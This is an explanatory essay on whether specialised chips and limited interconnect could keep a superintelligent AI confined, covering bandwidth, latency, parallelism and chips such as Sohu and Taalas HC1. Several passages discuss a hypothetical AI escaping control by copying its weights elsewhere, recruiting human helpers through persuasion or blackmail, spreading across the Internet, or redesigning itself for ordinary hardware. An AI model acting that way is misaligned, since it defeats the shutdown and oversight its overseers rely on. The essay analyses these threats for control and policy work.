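# Whether specialised hardware could keep a superintelligent system off existing chips

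## Chips, links and the two jobs of training and running a model

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some people argue that such a system would be so large, or so unlike today's AI, that it could run only on hardware made specially for it. On this view, it could not spread to the installed base, which is all the chips already in use, whoever owns them. Others reply that programmers can adapt software to existing chips and split a large system across many of them, even over slow connections.

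Nobody has built a superintelligent system or knows what design one would have, so the relevant hardware facts come from present AI models. Most of these facts concern how fast data can move.

### What an accelerator does

Current AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use. The best-known kinds are the GPU, sold mainly by NVIDIA, and Google's TPU. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a TPU as basically a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Matrix multiplication means multiplying long lists of numbers together and adding up the products, and it makes up nearly all the work of a current AI model. A specialised chip gives up some of an ordinary accelerator's generality to run one family of models, or one model, faster or more cheaply.

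A model's weights are the numbers it stores. A toy model with weights 0.5 and −1, given the inputs 3 and 2, computes 0.5 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = −0.5. That result is an activation, an intermediate value specific to those inputs. In a real model, it would feed into the next layer. Each layer is one round of such multiplications, and large models have dozens of layers.

Now suppose the right answer was 0.5. The output was too low by 1, and each weight contributed to the error in proportion to the input it multiplied, so the corrections are 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second. These corrections are the gradients. (Textbooks give them the opposite sign and subtract them, which has the same effect.) Training applies only a small fraction of each correction. If that fraction is one twentieth, the weights become 0.65 and −0.9, and the output for the same inputs rises to 0.15, closer to the target.

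In real models, as in the toy case, every weight has its own gradient, so a model with a trillion weights produces a trillion gradients at each step of training. The activations that pass from one layer to the next are far fewer, perhaps thousands of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word).

A chip needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic, because a model's weights have to travel from memory to the part of the chip that multiplies. According to *All About Rooflines*, part of How To Scale Your Model, an NVIDIA H100 GPU performs a trillion operations in about a millisecond, while its memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip can therefore do roughly 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a model answers a single user, the chip does only about two operations for each weight it fetches, one multiplication and one addition, so its multiplying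 units are idle most of the time. Serving many users at once reduces this idle time, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

Memory also has to be large enough. Kimi K2.5, a model NVIDIA uses in its performance comparisons, has one trillion weights, which would fill one terabyte at one byte per weight. NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so one replica (a complete copy of the weights) needs at least four GPUs.

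### The ladder of data speeds

When a replica spans several chips, data must travel between them over links called the interconnect, which get slower as the distance grows. The table gives the speed at each step for a Rubin GPU in its standard rack of 72, then for a line between cities and a home connection. The one-terabyte model is the basis for comparison in the last column.

| Link | Gigabytes per second, one way | Slower than the row above by | Time to move one terabyte |
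|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chip's own package | 19,200 | – | 0.05 seconds |
| NVLink, between GPUs in a rack | 1,500 | 13 times | 0.7 seconds |
| Data-centre network, per GPU | 225 | 7 times | 4.4 seconds |
| Leased line between cities | 50 | 4.5 times | 20 seconds |
| Home connection, downloading | 0.0125 | 4,000 times | 22 hours |

The top three rows use NVIDIA's specifications for the rack. NVIDIA adds both directions together for links between chips, so the table halves those figures. The specifications list 19.2 terabytes per second for memory and 3 for NVLink, but an NVIDIA technical description of the same GPU lists 22 and 3.6. The choice hardly changes how the speeds compare with one another. Older chips show a similar pattern at lower speeds. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* puts the previous generation at about 8 terabytes per second for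 memory and 1.8 for NVLink, again counting both directions of the link.

For the line between cities, Lumen's *Wavelength Solutions* offers private point-to-point connections at 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so the fastest carries 50 gigabytes per second. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen and Ciena Transmit 1.2 Tbps Wavelength Service Across 3,050 Kilometers* (2025) describes a trial in which a single wavelength carried three times as much. The table's home figure is the download speed of a plain broadband service, which offers 100 megabits per second down and 20 up. The American telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), counts this service as available to 96.9% of Americans, and many homes can buy something faster.

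The leased line is much slower per chip than the data-centre network, even though their speeds look similar, because each GPU has its own network connection while all the chips at a site share the line out. (A site here means a group of chips joined by fast interconnect; links between sites are slow.) NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs. If they shared one 400-gigabit line, each would get 1.25 megabytes per second, a tenth of the home download speed. An owner with enough money can rent many lines or light up unused fibre, so the real figure depends on how much capacity the owner has paid for.

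Everything so far concerns bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Latency is the time one message takes to arrive, and extra spending improves it much less. Verizon reports an average transatlantic round trip of 70.4 milliseconds for October 2026. *Seattle, USA → Ashburn, USA RTT* (2026) reports an average round trip of 61.5 milliseconds for 50 test messages between Seattle and Ashburn, Virginia, 1.7 times the theoretical minimum of about 36 milliseconds for 3,704 kilometres of fibre. Inside a building, a hundred metres of fibre adds about half a microsecond each way.

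The size of a message determines whether latency or bandwidth is the main limit on how fast it arrives. On a 400-gigabit-per-second line across the Atlantic, 16 kilobytes take a third of a microsecond to send but arrive some 35 milliseconds later. Nearly all of that delay is latency, so ten more lines would not shorten it. A terabyte takes 20 seconds to send on the same line, and latency adds almost nothing to that time.

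### Training and inference

Inference means running a finished model. A language model reads its input and then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token normally needs a pass through all the layers, and each pass has to wait for the last one to finish, so small delays inside the model add up over a long answer. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* treats latency as a new consideration for inference. It also describes a change in memory use, since the chips have to hold intermediate values for the conversation so far as well as the weights.

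Very little of this data needs to leave the replica. Its chips exchange activations with one another, but only text passes in and out. At 100 tokens per second and about four bytes per token, the output is about 400 bytes per second. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second could carry more than six thousand such streams.

Training produces the weights. The chips pass a large batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, work backwards through the layers to find the gradients, adjust every weight, and repeat with the next batch. Training takes several times as much memory as inference for the same model, because the chips must also store the gradients, the activations needed for the backward pass and, with the usual methods, running averages of earlier gradients. Training tolerates latency better than inference because each step processes many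 tokens together. But when several replicas of the model train together, they have to share their gradients, one for every weight.

An interconnect cap is a deliberate limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example in which a group of 128 chips have fast links to each other, but their outside connection is only fast enough for inference tokens and too slow for training gradients.

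### Sharing the work among chips

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes data parallelism, in which each copy of a model trains on its own subset of the data, updates its weights and then synchronises with the others. Ordinarily, a full set of gradients crosses the link at each training step, which amounts to two terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes per gradient. If each copy fills a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the rack's combined network connections can send this in about an eighth of a second, while a single 400-gigabit-per-second leased line needs 40 seconds. Low-communication training reduces this traffic, often by as much as a factor of 500 according to the paper, by letting copies train alone for many steps and exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023.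 Copies used for inference don't need to exchange anything, because each answers its own requests.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across several chips. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and the chips have to combine these parts before they can continue, typically twice per layer. A model with 100 layers needs about 200 exchanges for every token it generates. Each exchange may carry only kilobytes of data, but all the chips have to wait for it. Training adds a similar number of exchanges on the backward pass, and each exchange in training carries activations or gradients for thousands of tokens at once. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a server or a rack, where the links are fastest.

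Pipeline parallelism assigns each chip a run of consecutive layers. With 100 layers on four chips, the first chip computes layers 1 to 25 and sends its activations to the second, which computes the next 25, and so on. Each token therefore requires three transfers between chips. If a layer's output is 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, each transfer is about 16 kilobytes. Training also sends a matching set of gradients back through the chips in reverse order. When there is only one request, three of the four chips are idle at any moment. Engineers fill this idle time with other users' requests or, in training, with other pieces of the batch.

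Large installations combine these methods. Many current models also use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to only a few of the sub-networks in a layer. When the sub-networks are on different chips, any chip may have to send data to any other. NVIDIA cites this traffic as a reason its racks connect all 72 GPUs to one another.

### Running at all, running fast enough, and training

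Claims about what hardware a superintelligent system would need often fail to separate three questions that can easily have different answers: whether the system can run on a given chip at all, whether it would run fast enough there to matter, and whether anyone could train it there.

Whether a chip can run a model at all depends mostly on storage and software. A general-purpose chip can multiply and add in whatever order a program specifies, and weights that do not fit in memory can stay on a disk until the chip needs them. A desktop computer with a drive that reads five gigabytes per second can run the trillion-weight model, but if the model uses every weight for every token, the computer will produce only one token every 200 seconds.

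Hardly anyone would call that fast enough. Four Rubin GPUs can read the same terabyte from their own memory in 13 milliseconds, which allows at most about 77 tokens per second for a single user, before counting delays on the links between the GPUs. The desktop is some 15,000 times slower. The threshold lies between those speeds and depends on the task and the algorithm. A system that has to react to events in real time needs far more speed than one with months to work on a problem, and many slow copies can sometimes replace a fast one if the work divides well. If far more computing power exists than a newly found algorithm needs, a situation called a hardware overhang, even rather poor chips might be fast enough.

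Training a model is a much bigger job than running one copy of it. NVIDIA compares its hardware generations using the example of a model with 10 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. A single copy writing 100 tokens per second would need more than 30,000 years to produce that many, and training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. Chips that could never have trained a system may therefore still be able to run it once somebody has the finished weights. The weights are an ordinary file, and the one-terabyte example would take 20 seconds to send over a leased line or 22 hours to download to a house.

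## The argument that hardware would confine such a system

A copy of the weights can reach another building in seconds, so the argument for confinement depends on the copy being nearly useless once it arrives. The two usual reasons for expecting this are great size and an unusual design, and both came up in online discussions in late 2023. The participants offered rough estimates and no experiments, so their reasoning deserves more attention than their numbers.

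### How much a system depends on unusual hardware

The underlying idea is a little older. Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, which variables matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested a variable about hardware, and his answer appears under his name in *Which variables are most important for predicting and influencing how AI goes?*, a copy of the poll on a sister site. He asked how dependent an AGI would be on idiosyncratic hardware. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

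Byrnes accepted that any algorithm can run on any hardware, but wrote that in practice every algorithm runs faster and uses less energy on hardware designed for it. He said the gain could fall anywhere between perhaps 10%, for an AGI that already runs perfectly well on widely available chips, and a trillionfold speedup, for an AGI suited to a room-sized quantum computer that only one company knows how to make.

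If an AGI depended heavily on specialised hardware, governments would have some chance of controlling who ran it, even if everyone knew how the algorithm worked. Byrnes called this hope "pretty far-fetched", but thought the control might last at least a couple of years, until somebody reinvented, stole or reverse-engineered the chip.

Another participant thought the gain from custom hardware was too predictable to be an interesting variable. This person would have been surprised by a gain of more than 100 times over the chips that other major AI companies use, and was willing to bet on less than 10, but took a gain of 1,000 times over a laptop processor for granted. Byrnes was less sure and said he had given the matter very little thought. He put the chance of an overwhelming quantum speedup below 5%, but a hundredfold gain from a custom chip over a GPU would have surprised him less, because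 GPUs do far fewer things at once than a brain does and a custom chip might close much of that gap. He also thought exotic hardware might save a lot of energy but make less difference otherwise.

The disagreement matters because a tenfold gain would do little to confine a system to custom hardware. Suppose a system runs on 100 custom chips, each doing the work of ten ordinary accelerators. Someone with 1,000 accelerators could match it, provided the work divides well, and someone with 100 could get the same answers in ten times as long. A thousandfold gain raises the requirement to 100,000 accelerators, which by NVIDIA's estimate would fill two and a half 100-megawatt data centres. A millionfold gain raises it to 100 million. The argument for confinement therefore depends on a gain well towards the upper end of the continuum, and neither participant expected a speed gain that large.

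### The argument as people made it in 2023

One commenter, who reported working on inference software, expected future models to use irregular sparsity, a design in which each unit of a network connects to an arbitrary few others. The commenter argued that a large enough model would run at a tolerable speed only on chips built for this design, and thousands of times slower on other hardware. In the commenter's view, such a model would be "trapped" as long as those chips existed only in a few central data centres.

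The commenter wanted regulators to use this by keeping the newest AI chips in known facilities and having robots use separate chips without the circuitry for joining a cluster. The commenter also predicted that new models might make all existing chips obsolete several times over, as had happened with computer graphics.

The comparison with graphics weakens the argument, though. When new graphics cards made the old ones obsolete, millions of people bought the new ones. If AI chips followed the same course, the special hardware would be widespread after a few years, and a model that needed it could run in many places. The hardware would therefore confine the system only for a while, and after that confinement would depend entirely on governments controlling sales.

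The argument from size appears most fully in the comments under *AI 43 Functional Discoveries*, a round-up of AI news. One commenter argued that people could always shut down a misbehaving AI, if necessary by pulling the breakers in its data centre. Another objected that a system with superhuman skill at persuasion, hacking or blackmail might already have human helpers and a second copy elsewhere. The first commenter replied that a second copy would need a cluster with fast links, because they thought activations were too large for scattered computers to host a leading model in any meaningful way.

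The commenter guessed that a model of GPT-4's class needed about 128 H100 GPUs, that human-level performance might need around 1,000, and that superhuman performance might need anywhere from 2,000 to 100,000. Governments could then keep a register of every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model. If an escaped system did harm, investigators could trace it to the racks it ran on, and data centres everywhere could refuse to run it.

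Even the lowest of these figures is probably too high for a minimal copy. According to *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a model with 1.6 trillion weights at one byte each fits in the memory of 20 H100s, and 128 H100s have more than six times as much memory. The extra chips help a company serving the public because they hold more users' conversations and produce answers faster, but an escaped copy might have no users. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did not give the model's size, so nobody outside the company could check the guess directly. Newer chips also have more memory, and 36 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, half of one rack, have as much as 128 H100s.

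The larger figures are based on the observation that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each further improvement takes several times more computing power than the last. This relationship mostly describes training. Developers commonly enlarge a model and its training text in equal proportion, in which case using 100 times more computing power in training produces a model only 10 times larger. The number of chips needed to hold one copy then grows much more slowly than the computing power needed to train it.

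In a related discussion, one participant claimed that a superintelligent system could not afford to keep running on stolen computers and stolen funds, and cited an estimate that brains are about 1,000 times more power-efficient than computers. A sceptic replied that, since the brain uses 20 watts, a human-level AI would then need 20 kilowatts, which would cost about six euros an hour at German electricity prices, less than a human worker. The first participant answered that superintelligence would need at least 1,000 times more power, or 20 megawatts.

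At the same German price, 20 megawatts costs about 58 million euros a year. Most thieves could not afford that, and such a load would be hard to hide. But a 100-megawatt data centre uses five times as much power, and a large company or a government could easily pay the bill. So even on the pessimistic participant's assumptions, the system could spread to anyone who wanted to run it and could pay that much.

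### The premises

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. The system is very large, or its design is very unlike that of current models.
2. Only special hardware, meaning unusual chips or an unusually large site, can run it at a useful speed.
3. This hardware exists in only a few places, and the authorities know where they are.
4. Slow links cannot join ordinary chips into a substitute.
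5. Nobody, including the system itself, can redesign it to need less.

The conclusion that the system could not spread depends on all five premises. A small system of conventional design would run on servers that thousands of companies own. A large or unconventional system could still spread if ordinary chips ran it fast enough to be useful.

A need for special hardware would not confine the system if many people had that hardware. Another participant under *AI 43 Functional Discoveries* thought that governments could probably track data centres with 1,000 or more GPUs, but that this would be harder at around 100, and that a server with around 10 could be hidden in almost any room in a developed country. The participant also doubted that controls on sales would hold, and thought that NVIDIA's manoeuvring around the rules, Chinese ingenuity and smuggling had already mostly defeated the American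 limits on GPU exports to China.

If slow links were good enough, the owner of many small sites could combine them, and the size of any one site would no longer matter. If the system could be redesigned, a smaller or translated version could run elsewhere while the original stayed locked in its data centre. One participant in the discussion of irregular sparsity suggested, as an objection, that an AGI given time to think on its original hardware could design a successor for a gaming graphics card.

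An argument that needs this many premises can easily be weaker than it seems. If each premise had a probability of 80% and they were all independent, the conclusion would have a probability of only 33%. The true figure could be higher because the premises are not really independent, since a design that resists translation to ordinary chips probably also resists being split across them. The commenter who proposed registering clusters made a more modest claim, that it would make an escape much more difficult. This could be true even if several of the premises held only in part or for a few years.

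### Too large, or differently built

The two reasons for confinement, a model's size and its dependence on unusual chips, are easy to confuse, and the comment about irregular sparsity combined them in a hypothetical model with both properties. They need different evidence. The figure of 128 H100s, for example, is not evidence that a model would need unusual chips, because H100s are ordinary ones.

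A system confined only by its size would run on standard accelerators, but few sites would have enough of them. This confinement would probably weaken gradually, because more sites could run the system as chips gained memory, new data centres opened, and engineers found ways to store weights in fewer bits and make better use of slow links. The same weights and nearly the same software would work at each new site, so nobody would need to understand the system to move it.

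Extra sites full of ordinary chips might not help a differently built system at all. If each chip ran the design a million times too slowly, 10,000 of them together would still be far too slow. This confinement could end suddenly if somebody found an efficient way to do the same computation on a GPU. It could also end if other companies copied the specialised chip or its maker began selling it widely, and a successful chip would give them a strong commercial reason to do so.

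Unusual designs are worth taking seriously. *Hardware Hedging* points out that most important scientific computing is highly serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, and that deep learning is exceptional in how well it divides among many chips. This could change if a new training method learned so much from each example that developers preferred it even though it was hard to spread across machines. Developers might also return to recurrent networks, which work through a text in order and would need to pass activations and gradients between machines constantly during training.

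Both of these possibilities would make it harder to train a system on scattered chips, but they don't show that the finished system would be harder to run there. A recurrent network would write its answers one token at a time, much as current models do. The unusual design would keep a finished model off ordinary chips only if it made inference slow on them, as the commenter expected irregular sparsity to do.

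### The first reply: training with little communication

One participant had said that an escaped AI with any common sense would distribute itself, so stopping it might eventually require destroying the entire Internet. The defender of confinement answered that the Internet lacked the computers and bandwidth to host a leading model. The earliest technical objection was that low-communication training methods, such as DiLoCo, were evidence that slow connections were less of an obstacle than this answer implied.

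The defender replied that such training assumes each site can already hold the whole model. Each copy would need 128 H100s, so the method would not help people who could not host one. The defender imagined 4,000 people with RTX 2060 gaming cards and home connections that upload at 30 to 1,000 megabits per second. To run a single copy of GPT-4, they would have to send activations over those connections, which might be no faster than one card reading the weights from its own drive.

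The defender was right about low-communication training. The reply used a result about training to answer a claim about inference, and that result doesn't show that a group of small machines can run a model too big for any one of them. The result does matter for mid-sized owners. If several companies each had enough chips to run one copy, low-communication training might let them train the model together over ordinary network connections, and each could then run its own copy.

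The part about activations is less convincing. The 4,000 cards have about six gigabytes of memory each, or 24 terabytes together, which is more than twice the memory of 128 H100s. The activations passed on for one token in the earlier example came to about 16 kilobytes, which a 30-megabit connection can send in about 4 milliseconds. Latency is the bigger problem. A model of 1.6 terabytes would need at least 267 such cards, and a token passing through them one after another, at 30 milliseconds per transfer, would take about eight seconds. A single card reading the same weights from a drive at five gigabytes per second would take more than five minutes per token. The network would therefore be about 40 times faster than the defender's comparison suggests, but still far too slow for a conversation.

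The defender did not expect even this barrier to last. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a dollar would buy about 1,000 times as much computing power after 25 years. Without regulation, people might then have machines at home that could host such a model.

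## What specialised chips gain and what they exclude

A specialised chip can confine a system only if it outperforms ordinary accelerators by a very wide margin, probably a factor of a thousand or more. Chip designers have only a few ways to gain speed by giving up generality, and GPUs already use most of them.

### Where the gain comes from

Most of a simple processor's work is overhead rather than arithmetic. To multiply two numbers, it fetches an instruction, decodes it, reads the numbers, multiplies them and stores the result. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, so the processor repeats these steps 64 times. A matrix unit is a block of circuitry that does all 64 multiplications, and the additions that go with them, in a single instruction.

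Matrix units also reduce data movement. Each number in the two 4 × 4 matrices takes part in four multiplications, while each number in a pair of 128 × 128 matrices takes part in 128. If the multipliers pass numbers directly to their neighbours, the chip can fetch each number once instead of 128 times, which saves time and energy. Designers can save more by putting extra memory on the chip, so that fewer numbers have to come from outside.

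Using fewer bits per number saves space as well. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit whole numbers has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, which makes 256 pairs. Two 8-bit numbers make only 64 pairs, so roughly four small multipliers fit in the space of one large one. The numbers also take half as much memory and half as long to move. However, they are less precise, and a model's answers get worse if its weights have too few bits.

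Designers can also leave out circuits that AI models don't use. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI models don't. It also describes much of a GPU's circuitry for managing thousands of simultaneous tasks as overhead that a more specialised chip can avoid. These omissions exclude other programs, because a chip without a circuit for some operation has to build it from simpler ones, which is slow, or can't do it at all.

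A chip can get each of these gains only once. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had matrix units since 2017 and now do 8-bit arithmetic too, so a rival chip with the same features needs some other advantage over them.

### From general chips to narrow ones

A CPU, the main processor of an ordinary computer, can run any program and is good at programs full of decisions and dependent steps, but it is poor at AI. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes how Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and how another team did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The gain was clearly large, although the projects also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the chips alone.

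A GPU applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. It can run almost any program that divides into many similar pieces, including every common type of neural network. It can also run long chains of dependent steps, but most of its units are then idle.

Google's TPU devotes more of its area to matrix units. The first version could only run trained models, and Google's engineers reported in 2017 that it did so 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day. They tested it on Google's own workloads, against a GPU that had no matrix units. Later TPUs also train models and handle nearly all current model designs. They do badly on programs that jump around in memory or keep changing the shape of their matrices.

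The start-up Cerebras keeps the matrix arithmetic programmable but makes one chip out of nearly a whole silicon wafer, which factories normally cut into dozens of chips. Willison (2024), in *28th August 2024*, gives its area as 57 times that of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself. Cerebras claimed 1,800 tokens per second on the smallest version of Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, and 450 on a version with 70 billion. Willison got 1,833 tokens per second from the company's public demonstration, so the claim about speed holds up. A fair comparison would be with 57 H100s, though, rather than one. Memory is also a limit, because 70 billion weights at two bytes each need 140 gigabytes, or at least four wafers.

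#### Sohu

The start-up Etched went further in 2024 when it announced Sohu, a chip that would run transformers and very little else. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token can draw directly on all the tokens before it. According to the launch post, Sohu could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's adverts, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, older image generators such as Stable Diffusion 2, or convolutional and recurrent networks. Etched claimed that specialising let the chip process more than 500,000 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and made it about ten times faster and cheaper than NVIDIA's B200 GPU.

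Those figures came from the vendor, Etched, which published them well before its first chips came back from the factory in early 2026, a date given in its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026). That announcement describes systems for inference in general and mentions neither Sohu nor a restriction to transformers. A company press release in AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip, $800M Raised* lists Mamba among the models the systems already run. Mamba is not a transformer but works much like the recurrent networks that Sohu ruled out. Kleiner Perkins, an Etched investor, says the founders' original bet on transformers grew into a broader bet on inference.

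Etched delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026, according to VCAonline's *Etched Raises $700M at a $21B Valuation*. Jane Street said it was pleased with the early results but gave no numbers. At the start of that month, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) reported that Etched had released no third-party benchmarks. The best-known attempt at a transformer-only chip became less specialised before any customer had one, and outsiders still can't say how much faster it is.

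#### Taalas

The most specialised chip runs only one model. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, builds a model's weights into the circuits, so the chip never has to fetch them from memory. Its first product, HC1, contains the Llama model with 8 billion weights. According to CNX Software (2026), users can still change how much text the model considers at once and add small adapters, which are sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour. Running a different model requires making a new chip, which takes about two months according to a Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

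Taalas claims more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, based on its own tests. *Taalas HC1*, from the newsletter kaitchup, puts Cerebras at about 2,000 on the same model and Groq, another maker of inference chips, at about 600. The newsletter's writer has worked for Taalas as a contractor but acknowledges that HC1 stores its weights in only three to six bits, which clearly hurts the quality of the answers.

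An H100 GPU can read 8 gigabytes from memory about 420 times per second, which limits it to about 420 tokens per second for one user at one byte per weight. By this rough comparison, HC1 is about 40 times faster, or 20 times if the GPU also stores its weights in four bits. The difference in total output is probably smaller, because a GPU leaves much less of its arithmetic capacity unused when it serves many users at once. An H100's theoretical peak is about 60,000 tokens per second across all users, although real systems fall well short of this.

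Size is a problem for this approach. HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip a factory can print in one piece, and holds 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, each with different contents. Denser circuits would reduce that number, but fixing a mistake in the model would still require manufacturing new chips.

The chip maker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 for up to $2.9 billion. AMD plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs but has not said when the resulting products will go on sale (AMD, 2026).

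Designing a chip for a single model doesn't confine the model to that chip. Taalas's HC1 can run only one model, which can also run almost anywhere else, including on a good laptop. Taalas measured the same model on two NVIDIA GPUs for comparison.

### Better design against smaller transistors

The vendors' figures combine several causes of improvement. A new chip may be faster because of its design, because its factory makes smaller transistors, or because it uses fewer bits per number. *Defying Moore* tries to separate the first two by examining how much AI work gains from moving a chip from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one without changing its design. A lower number means smaller, more densely packed transistors.

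The article sorts operations by whether they are limited by arithmetic, by memory, or by short delays that neither faster arithmetic nor faster memory would remove. Suppose a language model job takes 100 seconds on the old chip. Under the article's mix, arithmetic limits 64 of those seconds, memory 26 and the delays 10. Smaller transistors allow about 6.7 times as much circuitry, running about 2.2 times as fast, so the arithmetic speeds up 14.5 times and takes 4.4 seconds. The memory is a separate component and gets no faster, so its part still takes 26 seconds. If the delays shrink by the square root of the increase in circuitry, they take 3.9 seconds. The total is about 34 seconds, so the job runs only 2.9 times faster.

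The article's best case is a gain of 2.9 times, whereas people usually expect a factor of eight from three generations of smaller transistors. To check the method, the researchers used it to predict how much NVIDIA's A100 would improve on the older V100. They predicted a gain of 2.3 times for the language model BERT and measured 2.1, but for a recommendation model they predicted 1.8 and measured only 1.2. If anything, the method seems to overstate gains.

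The researchers then designed a specialised chip called Galileo for the 12-nanometre process. They simulated two versions, each meant to match a different newer GPU, but nobody has built either one.

| | Galileo G7 (12 nm) | A100 (7 nm) | Galileo G5 (12 nm) | H100 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, square millimetres | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
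| Memory, gigabytes | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Inference speed relative to the GPU | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training speed relative to the GPU | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Inference per unit of energy, relative to the GPU | 7 | 1 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Training per unit of energy, relative to the GPU | 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |

The smaller version has almost the same peak speed as the A100, so its advantage comes from keeping its multipliers busy. It sends data to the units that will need it without waiting for a request, and one transmission can serve many units. The H100 still outperforms it at training BERT, because the H100 automatically converts numbers to eight bits where it can. This conversion is also a form of specialisation, and the article argues that Galileo could adopt it.

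These results come from the designers' own simulation of the chip, and the tests used fairly small models. BERT's larger version has only about 340 million weights. A trillion-weight model needs a lot of memory, and Galileo has less than half the memory of the GPUs.

Even if the results are right, they pose a problem for the confinement argument. The specialised design is only one to three times as fast as a GPU and at most seven times as energy-efficient. The results also suggest that special hardware would be hard to monopolise. The article points out that American export controls aim to deny China chips at 7 nanometres and below, and that a good design made in an older factory might do the same work. It gives about 18 months as the usual time from detailed design to working chip. Byrnes's guess that control of an unusual chip might last a couple of years therefore looks reasonable, but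 control seems unlikely to last much longer.

### Why scattered zeros are hard for a GPU

A GPU may do far worse on a design that doesn't suit matrix units at all. The usual example is irregular sparsity. The commenter in the earlier discussion guessed that chips built for it would probably be about 100 times faster, and thought it possible that undiscovered designs would gain a factor of thousands from their own hardware. A sparse model has many weights equal to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. The weights below connect four inputs to four outputs.

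| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only five of the 16 multiplications affect the result, but a GPU's matrix unit does all 16 because it works on whole blocks and cannot skip single cells. A programmer can instead give each row to one of the GPU's ordinary units, with a list of the non-zero weights and their positions. The unit with the first row needs three steps, the second needs none, and the other two need one each. The job therefore takes three steps instead of four, a saving of a quarter, even though more than two thirds of the weights are zeros. The ordinary units are also much slower than the matrix unit, and looking up positions takes extra time, so in practice it is often faster to use the matrix unit and multiply all the zeros.

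NVIDIA handles this with structured sparsity, which its GPUs have supported since 2020. In every group of four neighbouring weights, at least two must be zero. The GPU stores the other two along with their positions, so each row takes exactly two steps and the peak speed doubles. The first row above breaks the rule, so the developer would have to set one of its weights to zero, probably the 2, and usually train the model a little more to recover accuracy. A model with 95% zeros gains no more from structured sparsity than a model with 50%.

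Specialised chips can run neural networks faster by skipping scattered zeros. Han and colleagues (2016), in *EIE*, simulated a chip that does this and found it 13 times faster than a GPU running the same networks uncompressed. Part of this gain came from compression, which let the weights fit in memory on the chip. Parashar and colleagues (2017), in *SCNN*, made a closer comparison and found their simulated design 2.7 times faster than a specialised chip that had similar resources but did not skip zeros.

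If only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, an ideal sparse chip does a thousandth of the multiplications. It could comfortably outperform a GPU, but probably by much less than a thousand times for a single copy of the model, because a GPU wouldn't need to store the zeros either. Storing two bytes for each non-zero weight and two for its position takes 500 times less memory than storing the full matrix. When a model answers one user, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so having less data to read could save most of that time even if the GPU did the sparse arithmetic inefficiently. That inefficiency would matter more in training or with many users, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

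### The hardware lottery

Hooker's essay is best known for the more general claim that a research idea can win the "hardware lottery", succeeding because it suits the available hardware and software and not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks stayed impractical until GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic they require. She also discusses capsule networks, a newer design for recognising images that relies on operations current accelerators do badly.

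If Hooker is right, there may be excellent designs that nobody has tested properly because they run badly on GPUs. This gives some support to the view that a superintelligent system will be very unlike current models.

However, the same process also makes such a system less likely to appear. Researchers test their ideas on the chips they have, so an idea that runs a thousand times too slowly on those chips never gets a large test, and the designs that survive suit common hardware. An AI system doing research would face the same constraint as long as its experiments ran on GPUs.

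The most likely exception is a company that designs a chip and a model together. Google comes closest, since it trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs. But people run its freely downloadable Gemma models, which were also trained on TPUs, on NVIDIA GPUs and laptops. Hooker also warned that specialised hardware raises the cost of trying anything different. A company that had spent billions on transformer chips would have a strong reason to keep building transformers, which also run on other companies' chips.

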